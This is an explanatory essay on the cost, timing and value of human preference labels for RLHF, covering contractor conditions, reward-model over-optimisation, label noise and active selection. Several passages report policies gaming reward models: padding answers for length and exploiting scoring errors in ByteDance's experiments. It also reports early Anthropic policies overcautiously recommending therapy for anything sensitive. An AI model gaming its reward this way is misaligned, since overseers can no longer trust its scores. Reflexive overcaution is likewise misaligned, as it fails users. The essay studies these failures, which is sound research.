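Most of Mercor's contractors appear to work part-time or irregularly, so a high hourly rate may not mean a high income. Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors $4 million a day in total, an average of $133 each. At $86 an hour, that is about an hour and a half of work a day. The figures come from different months, and the hourly average is the company's own.

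The same figures indicate how much expert judgement is available. The 100,000 hour-long labels would need 125,000 hours of judging, including the fifth that are discarded. Mercor's contractors together work that many paid hours in nearly three days, so they could supply the labels in that time if all of them were qualified. Getting 100,000 labels from tax accountants alone would take much longer, because far fewer contractors would qualify.

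The most detailed account of working life at these companies is *You Could Be Next*, a March 2026 investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). The reporter interviewed more than 30 workers. One of them, who uses the name Katya, joined a Mercor project where several hundred people were writing example questions, ideal answers and grading criteria. She had counted on the money for a flat deposit. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a manager told everyone it was cancelled.

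Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, and the introductory meeting began 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Tasks on that project appeared at short notice, and workers dropped what they were doing to claim them before they ran out. A later project was much like the first, but it had harder tasks with no extra time and paid $8 an hour less. Nearly all the workers interviewed said that demands grew while time limits shortened and pay fell. Wilkins similarly reports in *Short Changed* that Mercor ended thousands of contracts to restart the work at much lower rates.

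Workers also put in unpaid time. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 66% spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received any pay for this time. The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week. With eight unpaid hours of waiting on top of that, a wage of $15 an hour falls to $11.76. This was a small, union-run survey covering several kinds of data work, but interviews elsewhere also point to unpaid time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that contractors for the labelling platform Outlier said most of their time in training and meetings was unpaid.

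Some recruits never get much work. The Pulitzer Center (2025) counted more than 5,770 job adverts from Mindrift, another platform, in four months of 2025. Many people inside the company said they had completed sign-up and then spent weeks or months with an empty task list.

### What these conditions do to supply and quality

Vendors can be short of labellers, as Lambert observes, and still have idle workers, because demand comes in bursts and for particular skills. A vendor may have thousands of general writers without work while a customer waits for mathematicians. Keeping many people signed up also lets a vendor staff a new project within hours. The workers bear most of the cost of this arrangement. If vendors paid for eight hours of waiting alongside every 29 hours of work, labour costs would rise by 28%, and the $3.13 label would cost about $4.

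Good labellers also have reason to leave. Someone who can't predict next week's income will presumably take a steadier job when one comes up, and the vendor then has to train a replacement. Stiennon and colleagues kept their best labellers for the whole project, so they kept benefiting from having trained them. Frequent cancellations waste the effort of training labellers, although the weak job market for graduates and writers has so far kept new applicants coming.

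Time limits probably harm quality more directly. More than half of the surveyed workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, paid by the hour regardless of how many comparisons a person completed, which removed one reason to rush.

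Pressure also distorts the record of how long the work takes. Chris, a television writer described in *You Could Be Next*, worked under software that tracked his time to the second. After seeing colleagues removed from projects for being slow, he began switching the timer off while he read instructions, and he kept working unpaid when he ran over the time limit. The vendor's records therefore understate how long his tasks took. A company that uses those records to set its next time limit will set it too low, and a developer that uses them to estimate *t* will underestimate the human time its labels need.

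Other workers save time by using AI, which the data companies forbid. A retail specialist in the same investigation had to write requests that a model couldn't handle. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software, asked chatbots to make her requests harder, and used another chatbot to make the result sound human. In September, *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that several contractors who helped train OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI tools. The agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for such shortcuts.

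None of these accounts measures how many labels are wrong as a result, so the effect on the finished models is uncertain. But the developer does lose money when a labeller passes a comparison to a chatbot, because it pays dollars for a judgement it could have bought directly for less than a cent. It also pays for audits meant to catch this, which raise the cost of every honest label.

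## Why can the labels not all be collected in advance?

Training changes a model's answers, so labels collected beforehand become a poorer guide to the answers it gives later. Collecting all the labels first would let the vendor work at a steady pace, let the developer check the labels before using them, and avoid leaving expensive computers idle during labelling. Many developers work this way, but it limits how far they can train the model before its answers start to get worse.

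### How labels go stale

Suppose labellers compare 50,000 pairs of answers from the starting model. Most of these answers are a few paragraphs long, and the longer ones are usually better because they leave less out. The reward model therefore learns to give longer answers higher scores. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the policy's answers soon become longer than any the labellers saw. By then the extra words are padding, but no labeller compared answers this long, so the reward model still scores longer answers higher and training continues to lengthen them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use length as an example of this failure. They had seen trained policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

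A reward model will score some unfamiliar answers too high and others too low. These errors would partly cancel out if the policy produced unfamiliar answers at random, but training favours whatever scores highly, including answers that the reward model overrates.

Those errors can be large. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two answers that Anthropic's researchers wrote to a question about US presidential elections. In one, the writer admitted not knowing and suggested Google. The other was a confident explanation with mistakes in it, including the claim that there are 270 electors (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win). The reward model scored the confident answer much higher. It had been trained only on answers written by models, which may be why its scores for human writing were so inaccurate.

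Some of Anthropic's early policies developed a bad habit of this kind, giving the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever users expressed displeasure. By then, their harmlessness scores were at the upper edge of the range that the labelled answers covered. More labels of the same kind would not have helped much, because labellers in those sessions had always picked the more harmful answer. The data therefore showed what to avoid, but little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request would look like.

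In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of label timing by training simulated robots and Atari-playing agents with the usual number of labels, all collected at the start of training. A program supplied the labels from each task's true reward, so human error played no part. The results were poor. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Early clips presumably show a beginner losing points far more often than winning them, so a reward model could learn that losing is bad without learning much about how to win.

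The team normally spread the labels over the whole run but asked for more of them early on, halving the labelling rate each time the total amount of training doubled. This gave the system a reasonable reward model at the start and still corrected it later. Human contractors didn't follow the schedule exactly. One simulated robot made irregular progress because a contractor strayed from it, and the team suspected that bunched labels were one reason why human feedback often did slightly worse than the program's feedback on the Atari games.

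### The over-optimisation curve

Researchers use KL divergence to measure how far training has moved a language model's policy from the starting model. For each answer the trained policy writes, they divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting model and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero when the two models are identical. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers from the starting model gives a divergence of about 1.8, and choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 gives about 5.9.

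Stiennon and colleagues found the rise and fall in summary quality described in the first section by training policies to different distances, one as far as 250. They attributed the fall to the reward model's limited capacity and the small, narrow set of summaries it had learned from. They ran this test on an earlier version of their reward model, so the final version may have remained reliable at greater distances.

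Measures that use no preference labels also become less reliable as models change. ROUGE, a standard formula for grading summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had only learned to imitate examples. On summaries from models trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

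Plotting many such curves with human judges would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models learned from its labels, policies trained against the smaller models, and the gold model then scored the results. The researchers write *d* for the square root of the KL divergence. When a system simply picks the best of *n* answers, its true gain in quality follows

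$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and under reinforcement learning it follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α mostly reflects how well the reward model tracks quality near the starting point, and β how quickly it loses track further away.

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.8 units, when *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1), or about 4.5 (a KL divergence of 20). If training continues to a *d* of 12.2 (a divergence of 148), the gain disappears and the answers are no better than the starting model's. Beyond that, they are worse. This decline is hard to detect from the smaller reward model's own score, which keeps rising after true quality starts to fall.

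In these experiments, the usual penalty for drifting worked like stopping the training early and did not raise the peak true score. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true scores at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy's true score did not start falling sooner.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that number, more labels led to better answers and less over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but going over the same comparisons four times brought none.

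A developer might therefore hope to buy enough labels at the start to cover all the drift to come. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far this can go. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$$

Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Once *K* passes ln *M*, more training brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

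The logarithm appears because training resembles picking the best item from a random sample. The best of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9, so a thousand times as many draws improves the result by only about half. The same arithmetic applies to drift, so a developer who wants to double the useful divergence has to square the number of labels, for example from 600 to 360,000. This calculation leaves out a constant for how much labels on one prompt help with another.

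Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of answers from one fixed model, again using a large reward model instead of people to label them. The formula fitted well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in most cases. Either way, the curve flattens early, so buying more labels at the start does little to make up for staleness. The theory assumes that nobody uses earlier labels to choose which pairs to compare, so its limit doesn't apply to labels collected in response to training.

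Training the policy directly on labels, without a reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too, with GPT-4 judging quality. The reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted those results closely, even though it describes a reward model, which these methods don't have.

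### Labelling while the model trains

The most thorough solution is to collect labels continuously, which Ziegler and colleagues tried in 2019. A formula set how many labels were needed at each point in training. For example, three-quarters of the run's planned labels had to arrive by the halfway point. Training paused if labels were late. To keep the labellers supplied, the system always kept at least 1,000 requests waiting, so some labels were for answers from a slightly older policy. The system retrained the reward model from scratch 19 times during training.

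Collecting labels during training made little or no difference on style tasks. When the task was to write cheerfully, labellers were evenly split between stories from a policy trained on 5,000 labels collected this way and one trained on 5,000 labels collected beforehand. When the task was vivid description, they preferred the online version 52% of the time. These tasks need few labels, and a cheerful sentence is probably easy to recognise whichever model wrote it.

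For summaries, the online version beat the offline version in 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles, when each was trained on 60,000 labels. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. These figures are uncertain because training runs varied a lot and the team couldn't afford to repeat them with human labels. In the same set of tests, a policy trained on 60,000 online labels lost to one trained on 30,000, by 60% to 40%.

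The system was harder to run than the results suggest, because labelling, reward modelling and reinforcement learning all depended on one another and a bug in any of them stopped everything. The researchers often had to switch back to offline training to find and fix the bug before restarting the online system.

Quality control suffered most. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, had to rebuild its checks to work at high speed, and label quality still fell. By the time the company identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's work. The team often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished. They also failed to notice that labellers were rewarding summaries that copied whole sentences, and blamed this partly on the difficulty of checking labels during online data collection.

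Waiting time is a further obstacle for longer texts. Asghari and colleagues' system updates its models after every 64 prompts. If 64 people working in parallel took five minutes to judge each set, 1,000 updates would involve 83 hours of waiting. All 64 labellers would also have to be on duty day and night for the whole run.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels in batches was the right compromise. Because the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, the developer has days or weeks to check each set of labels, and researchers can work on one part of the system at a time.

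### Working in batches

In 2022 Anthropic updated its models about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons. Each time, the team put its best policy into the chat interface, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike. This would give labellers less variety to judge, so the team put several versions of the policy into the interface at once.

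Labels on a better model's answers are more relevant, but people find those answers harder to tell apart. Meta collected the comparisons for *Llama 2* in 14 weekly batches, each on answers from the latest models. The share of pairs that annotators marked as only negligibly different, or couldn't decide between, rose sharply over time. Similarly, Anthropic's final reward model predicted labellers' choices 74% of the time on answers from the starting model, but only 67% of the time on answers from the later policies. So a developer who keeps labels up to date may need more of them to learn the same amount.

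Meta kept the same general procedure for its next models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes collecting new labels in every round and making the prompts more complex as the model improved, to focus on its remaining weaknesses.

The company has also run a much longer series of rounds on the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, or about one every six weeks. After each release, trained annotators compared new answers, and the team used their choices as the main signal for the next version. The team tried to make each step large enough to bring progress but small enough to avoid overfitting to the reward model. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased how much people used the characters in week-long trials. This is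 good evidence that rounds can keep producing gains for well over a year. It doesn't show how much the fresh labels contributed, because the team changed other things between versions and never released one trained on old labels for comparison.

Smaller developers have to fit their rounds to a vendor's timetable. Under the $500,000 contract that Lambert describes, the vendor delivers labels weekly for six weeks. The buyer discards more of the early batches, but by week four or five the labels should be visibly improving the model. At the previous section's rate of five minutes a label, this contract would require about 70 people working full time.

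Labellers need answers from a current model to compare, and their labels become outdated if engineers are still getting the system working. The developer therefore needs to have the training code, the tests and a plan for what to do with the results ready before the first delivery. A team that falls behind may spend the last weeks of its contract buying labels on the output of a model it does not trust.

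Postponing the work is difficult too. Buyers must book specialists in mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and vendors assign labellers to projects weeks or months in advance. If a training run is delayed by two weeks, the labellers may have moved on to another customer. Vendors also tend to favour customers with large budgets or famous names, so a new company may struggle to get labels quickly at a price it can afford.

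Lambert contrasts this with buying example answers written by people. A developer uses those at the start of training, before the model's own answers matter, so the examples don't become outdated in the same way and buying them is less urgent.

### How much do fresh labels help?

Anthropic trained two policies with the same settings, each on 44,000 human comparisons. For the first policy, people compared only answers from the starting model. For the second, a third of the comparisons used answers from the starting model, a third used answers from a system that picked the best of several, usually 16, and a third used answers from policies that the team updated each week. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Since the number of labels was equal, the advantage came from which answers people had judged, or possibly from the labellers themselves, whose work the team thought had probably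 improved during the project.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of rounds. If a developer covers the distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the true gain increases by β*d* ln *k*. With the made-up values above, reaching the peak in two stages would raise the gain from 1.8 to 3.0. That is probably optimistic, because the calculation assumes that every reward model is as good as the first, which presumably means buying about as many new labels each time. The researchers didn't test the calculation. New labels also don't remove every error, since a reward model that relies on noisy clues near the starting point will do so again in the next round.

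A more recent proof addresses the total number of labels. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, studied policies that learn directly from comparisons, in a simplified mathematical setting. Let *C* measure how poorly the starting model's answers cover those of the ideal policy; it is large when the best answers are ones that the starting model rarely gives. Let *R* be the greatest distance that training might have to cover, and ε the error that the developer will accept. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the number of labels needed is

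$$\text{offline: } \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{in rounds: } \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With *C* = 1,000, *R* = 3.5 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 100,000 labels offline and about 3,600 in rounds. The omitted constants can be large, so these numbers are too unreliable for planning a budget. The gap arises because an offline developer has to learn fine distinctions between excellent answers from a model that hardly ever produces one. When labels are collected in rounds, the first batch only needs to move the policy in roughly the right direction. The policy then produces better answers, and the next batch of labels goes to comparisons that matter more.

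The proof requires each batch to contain at least about *C* labels, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. In the example, four rounds would be enough. Labelling in a few batches suits the way vendors work much better than labelling continuously. Kim and colleagues also propose a method that needs only two rounds. In each round, half of the answers come from the current policy and half from a fixed selection designed to cover the range of possible answers. The developer can prepare this selection before training starts.

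Their own experiments also favoured fresh answers, and they cite eight studies from 2024 in which online methods significantly outperformed offline ones. But these methods need a judge to be available whenever the policy changes, and at least one of the eight studies used an AI model as the judge. The results show that judging current answers is useful, but not that a developer could get human judgements fast enough to benefit. The researchers also note that repeated training on one AI judge's choices can lead to overfitting.

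Older labels, and labels on other models' answers, can still be useful. Anthropic collected nearly all its comparisons on answers from a model with 52 billion parameters. Policies less than a fiftieth of that size also improved when trained against the resulting reward models, though their training was less stable. Labels on one subject can also be useful for another. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model learned only from summaries of Reddit posts, but it agreed with labellers on news summaries 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). But Lambert cites research in which labels on a model's own answers worked better for RLHF than popular datasets that pool answers from many models. He adds that the need for such labels is not well documented.

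How far the model has to change seems to matter most. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, found that the best results required learning online when the ideal policy was far from the starting one. Labels collected beforehand still gave the learner a useful head start. That work used simple decision problems rather than language models, but Meta did something similar with Llama 3. In each round, it trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, but used only the latest batches when it adjusted the policy directly on people's choices.

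## How much does each additional label improve a model?

Each doubling of the dataset improves a reward model by about the same small amount, so the second 100,000 labels help much less than the first 100,000. Part of the improvement in the reward model also does not carry over to the model that people use.

### The measured returns

Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer a person chose. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 of their comparisons between summaries. Doubling the number of labels raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

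If that trend continued from 64,000 labels to a million, which is just under four doublings, the gain would be

$$1.1 \times \log_2 \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{64{,}000} \approx 4.4 \text{ points}$$

At $3.13 each, the extra 936,000 labels would cost $2.9 million. The first doubling would cost about $200,000 and the fourth about $1.5 million, for about the same gain. A reward model five or six times as large would also add 4.4 points without any more human time, but it would need more computing to score each answer. These estimates are extrapolations, because the measurements stopped at 64,000 labels.

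Other datasets show the same pattern at different rates. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports roughly equal gains from each doubling of the data for Anthropic's conversations. For *Llama 2*, accuracy was still rising when Meta had used all its comparisons. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compares four public datasets using models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave the highest average gain, 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling. On all four datasets, the larger models gained less from each doubling, perhaps because they had already learned more of the information in the labels.

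A curve of accuracy against the amount of labelled data can appear to level off before it does. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a very small model matched human choices 60.4% of the time when trained on 10% of a dataset, 63.1% with 20%, 65.6% with 40% and 64.9% with 50%. The paper describes this as diminishing returns and chooses 30% of the data as the best trade-off. But accuracy rose by about 2.6 points with each doubling from 10% to 40%, and the step from 40% to 50% is only about a third of a doubling, which is too small to establish a plateau.

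On simple tasks, additional labels eventually stop improving a model. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to write cheerfully or descriptively, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels gave similar results. Labellers preferred the 5,000-label model's text to the 20,000-label model's 48% of the time for cheerfulness and 47% of the time for description.

For summaries, the same team reported significant gains up to 60,000 labels, as measured by ROUGE, a word-overlap formula. On Reddit posts, the average ROUGE score rose from 10.1 with 15,000 labels to 11.0 with 30,000 and 11.2 with 60,000. But on news articles the smallest dataset did best, with scores of 29.6, 27.0 and 28.7 respectively. Human judges preferred the 60,000-label model to the 15,000-label one 79% of the time on Reddit posts but only 47% on news. Training runs varied too much for single comparisons like these to be conclusive, but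 performance on summaries clearly didn't level off at 5,000 labels as it did on style.

The subjects that labels cover can matter more than the number of labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin also tested their reward models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for chat, safety and reasoning. Adding more labels from the same dataset often did not improve scores and sometimes lowered them. Models trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF outperformed those trained on 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset.

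*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of prompts and the number of answers per prompt separately, using 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each. One series used every question and varied the number of solutions per question, and the other kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions. For the same total number of solutions, the reward model learned more from extra questions than from extra solutions per question. The labels marked solutions as right or wrong rather than recording preferences, but if preferences behave the same way, having labellers judge several answers to one prompt saves less than it seems to.

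### How noisy are the labels?

Label noise means wrong labels caused by haste, misunderstanding or a missed mistake. Researchers usually look for it by giving several people the same comparison. In the summary project, two labellers agreed about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues' training labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening had no obvious effect on agreement.

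Agreement also depends on the task. *HREF* (2024) collected four opinions on each pair of answers, from annotators who had first judged at least nine out of ten easy pairs correctly. Agreement averaged 67% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. When Meta's evaluators compared Llama 2 with other chatbots, they agreed least when the two models were about equally good.

An agreement rate implies an error rate if every comparison has a right answer and people make mistakes independently. Let *e* be the chance that one labeller is wrong. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

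$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.73$$

which gives *e* ≈ 0.16. Each labeller is wrong about 16% of the time. A perfectly reliable choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information, and a choice with this error rate carries

$$1 + e \log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e) \approx 0.36 \text{ bits}$$

If 84% of labels are correct, a developer would need nearly three of them to get as much information as from one perfect label. The errors also make reward models look worse than they are. A model that always picked the right answer would match only 84% of the labels, and a measured gain of 1.1 points would correspond to a true gain of about 1.6.

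### When disagreement is a difference of taste

That calculation is wrong if people disagree because they want different things. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair 84% of people prefer one answer and 16% the other. Two labellers would still agree 73% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether labellers are careless or are careful but have different tastes.

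*CleanRM* (2026) gives an example in which annotators who value emotional validation or unintrusive support may choose a different answer from the one the paper regards as the true preference. The paper treats this difference as noise. But when someone wants comfort rather than advice, their label accurately records what would help them. If a developer treats that label as a mistake and trains towards the majority's answer, people like them get a model that suits them less.

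Published estimates of label noise mix random mistakes with patterns that a model can learn, such as a shared taste or a consistent bias. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise at 3.6% in NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset and 39% in Anthropic's dataset. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) lists estimates between 15% and about 42% for open datasets. The 39% can't all be random mistakes. If it were, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of the labels, yet Anthropic's reward model matched 74% of labels on answers from the company's starting model. Much of this supposed noise must therefore follow a learnable pattern.

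Mistakes probably explain more of the disagreement about summaries. The labellers had written criteria, and a summary either reports the post faithfully or doesn't. Researchers who discussed their disagreements then agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that one of them had often missed something, though some may have just given in. Discussion is less likely to settle whether a condolence message should be warm or brief.

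### More opinions or more comparisons?

In the summary project, using the majority vote of three labellers instead of one labeller's choice raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, almost exactly as the error model predicts. If labellers and researchers err equally often, 72% agreement implies that each is wrong about 17% of the time. A majority of three labellers would then be wrong about 7.5% of the time and would agree with a researcher in 78% of cases.

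The result also counts against the explanation that some pairs are obvious and the rest are pure toss-ups. On a toss-up, the majority of three opinions predicts a researcher's choice no better than a single opinion does, so taking the majority wouldn't have raised agreement.

Even so, labelling the same pair more than once is usually a poor way to spend a training budget. With an error rate of 16%, three labels on three different pairs carry 1.09 bits. Three labels on the same pair carry about 0.71 bits, even if the developer records whether the vote was unanimous, because the second and third labellers mostly confirm the first one's choice. Labelling everything three times also means covering a third as many pairs. At 1.1 points per doubling, a reward model would lose about 1.7 points, which the cleaner labels would have to make up.

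When labellers are very unreliable, labelling the same pair repeatedly gives almost as much information as labelling separate pairs. If they were wrong 40% of the time, three labels on one pair would carry 0.084 bits and three on separate pairs 0.087. Repeated labels are also worth buying for a test set, where a wrong label distorts every later measurement, and for finding out how much people disagree. To measure disagreement, the developer should keep the individual votes, since a majority verdict discards the minority's preference.

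### Quality against quantity

Giving labellers more help is another way to get better labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a test in which the same labellers worked on three similar sets of existing preference pairs. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised a reward model's average test score from 71.0 to 71.4. With AI-written notes on what a good answer to each prompt needed, the score reached 72.1. When the labellers also used search engines, ran code and consulted chatbots, it reached 74.2.

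The full procedure therefore brought eight times the gain of plain labelling. It presumably also took longer per pair, and without those times we can't tell which method gained more per hour. But each doubling of the plain labels brings only a small gain, which limits what extra hours of plain labelling could add.

In the same project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs from public datasets did not improve on the initial reward model, but adding more checked pairs kept improving results. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. AI models did most of the checking, so this is stronger evidence for the value of careful selection than for the value of human labour.

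Correcting labels can help too. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels that a trained model disagreed with. This changed 25% of Anthropic's labels and 20% of the labels in a set of Reddit summaries. A policy trained on Anthropic's original labels beat its starting model 51.0% of the time, and one trained on the corrected labels beat it 55.7% of the time. On the summaries, the win rate rose only from 59.4% to 60.2%. For many of the disputed summary labels, either choice was probably reasonable.

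Shen, Sharma and Qin argue that label noise hardly matters, and call the datasets they tested "extremely noise invariant". When they reversed 30% of the labels at random, the reward model kept at least 90% of its original accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. This is because random reversals weaken a preference without overturning it. If 90% of people prefer answer A, reversing 30% of the labels still leaves A with a 66% majority.

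Yet the losses are large compared with the gains from extra labels. If a reward model with 70% accuracy keeps 95% of that accuracy, it drops to 66.5%. At 1.1 points per doubling, recovering those 3.5 points would take about nine times as many labels. In the worst combination, the model kept only 79% of its accuracy, which would take a model from 70% to 55%, not much better than guessing.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a quarter of the training labels with random ones, which reduced accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 80.4%. Replacing half reduced it to 75.7%. At the summary project's rate, discarding half the labels would lower accuracy by about one point. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but random labels seem to do considerably more harm than missing ones. Discarding the labels that people were unsure about didn't help in the summary project, though, presumably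 because a hesitant judgement is still right more often than a random guess.

### Why do the gains shrink?

Labelling errors affect the height of the curve of model improvement against number of labels more than its shape. Aouad and colleagues saw the gains flatten even in simulations with no labelling errors. They then added realistic noise, which reversed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, most often where the two answers were close in quality. The curve kept much the same shape, though their formula fitted the results slightly less closely. According to that formula, with constants left out, going from 64,000 comparisons to a million raises the best achievable improvement by only about 12%, however careful the labellers are.

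Another possibility is that many comparisons teach the reward model little because it can already predict the result. If it gives the chosen answer a 95% probability, the label changes its scores a tenth as much as a label on a pair it rates as even. As the model improves, it can predict the result for more of the randomly selected pairs. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) supports this explanation. With a fixed labelling budget, choosing pairs to which the reward model gave similar scores produced better policies. However, the labels were simulated, and the study assumed that every pair takes the same effort to judge, whereas people take longer over close pairs and make more mistakes on them.

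Results on real preference data suggest a limit to this approach. *Two Minds Better Than One* found that reward models learned faster from clear-cut pairs in Anthropic's dataset than from ambiguous ones. The two findings are compatible, because a pair can be hard for a reward model but easy for a person, for example when one answer contains a plain factual error that the model hasn't learned to detect. Such pairs are probably the most valuable to label. Merely choosing answers with different wording often helped Shen, Sharma and Qin's smallest model but made little difference to those with a billion parameters or more.

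The third explanation is that policy training makes poor use of the reward model. Hou and colleagues trained policies on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward kept rising, but results on mathematics and coding tests improved quickly at first and then levelled off. Using the same reward model to pick the best of several answers brought a much larger improvement than training the policy against it. The reward model could therefore identify better answers than the policy learned to write, and more labels alone would not have closed that gap.

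Larger policies also gained less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for a 200-billion-parameter one. On a test of general chat, a smaller reward model produced better policies than a larger one. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have fitted the noise in the human preferences, so the effects of noise and training methods can't be completely separated.

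A larger experiment suggests that errors in the reward model are the main obstacle. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, added 5 million training prompts to an original million without extra human labels, and the policy didn't improve. For about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the policy's answers above reference answers that were supposed to be the best available. The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references and scored highly because the policy had exploited the reward model's mistakes, a form of over-optimisation.

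The team then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, where the policy had the most room to improve and had found fewer ways to game the scoring. Training on these together with the original million raised a large model's average test score from 34.0 to 35.1. Starting with the mathematics and coding prompts raised it to 35.4, and human evaluators also preferred the result. In a similar test on a smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the policy worse.

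## Can fewer, better-chosen comparisons do the same work?

In simulation, fewer than 20,000 well-chosen comparisons have matched 200,000 ordinary ones. In this method, which researchers call active selection, the developer first estimates which judgements would improve the reward model most and pays only for those. Random pairs of answers would include many whose labels the model can already predict.

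### Finding the useful questions

Christiano and colleagues tried selecting comparisons in 2017. They trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the labels, and drew ten times as many pairs of video clips as they planned to show. Each reward model predicted which clip a person would choose, and the contractors saw the pairs on which the predictions varied most. The team called this method a crude approximation. In tests where a program supplied the labels, random pairs gave better results than selected ones on some tasks. Three models may be too few, since their predictions can easily differ by chance.

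Disagreement between reward models is a better guide to which comparisons to label than a close score. If every model gives answer A a 50% chance of being chosen, they all predict that people are split, and one more label will hardly change that. If half the models put the chance at 90% and half at 10%, the average is still 50%, but at least half of the models are badly wrong, and a label helps to show which. The variance of the predictions (their average squared distance from the mean) is 0 in the first case and 0.16 in the second.

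Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, approach the question through statistics. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer weighs them to produce a score. For a single feature φ, the information that a comparison gives about the weight is

$$(\phi_A - \phi_B)^2 \times p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the probability that a person chooses A. The second factor is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.05 for a pair that the model can call with 95% confidence. Their analogy is a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. But two nearly identical answers are also useless, because the first factor is then close to zero. The best pairs differ in substance and have an uncertain result.

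The paper tested eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models. Two rules from the classical theory of experimental design gave strong and stable results. They choose a whole batch of pairs together, which avoids labelling many pairs that teach the model the same thing.

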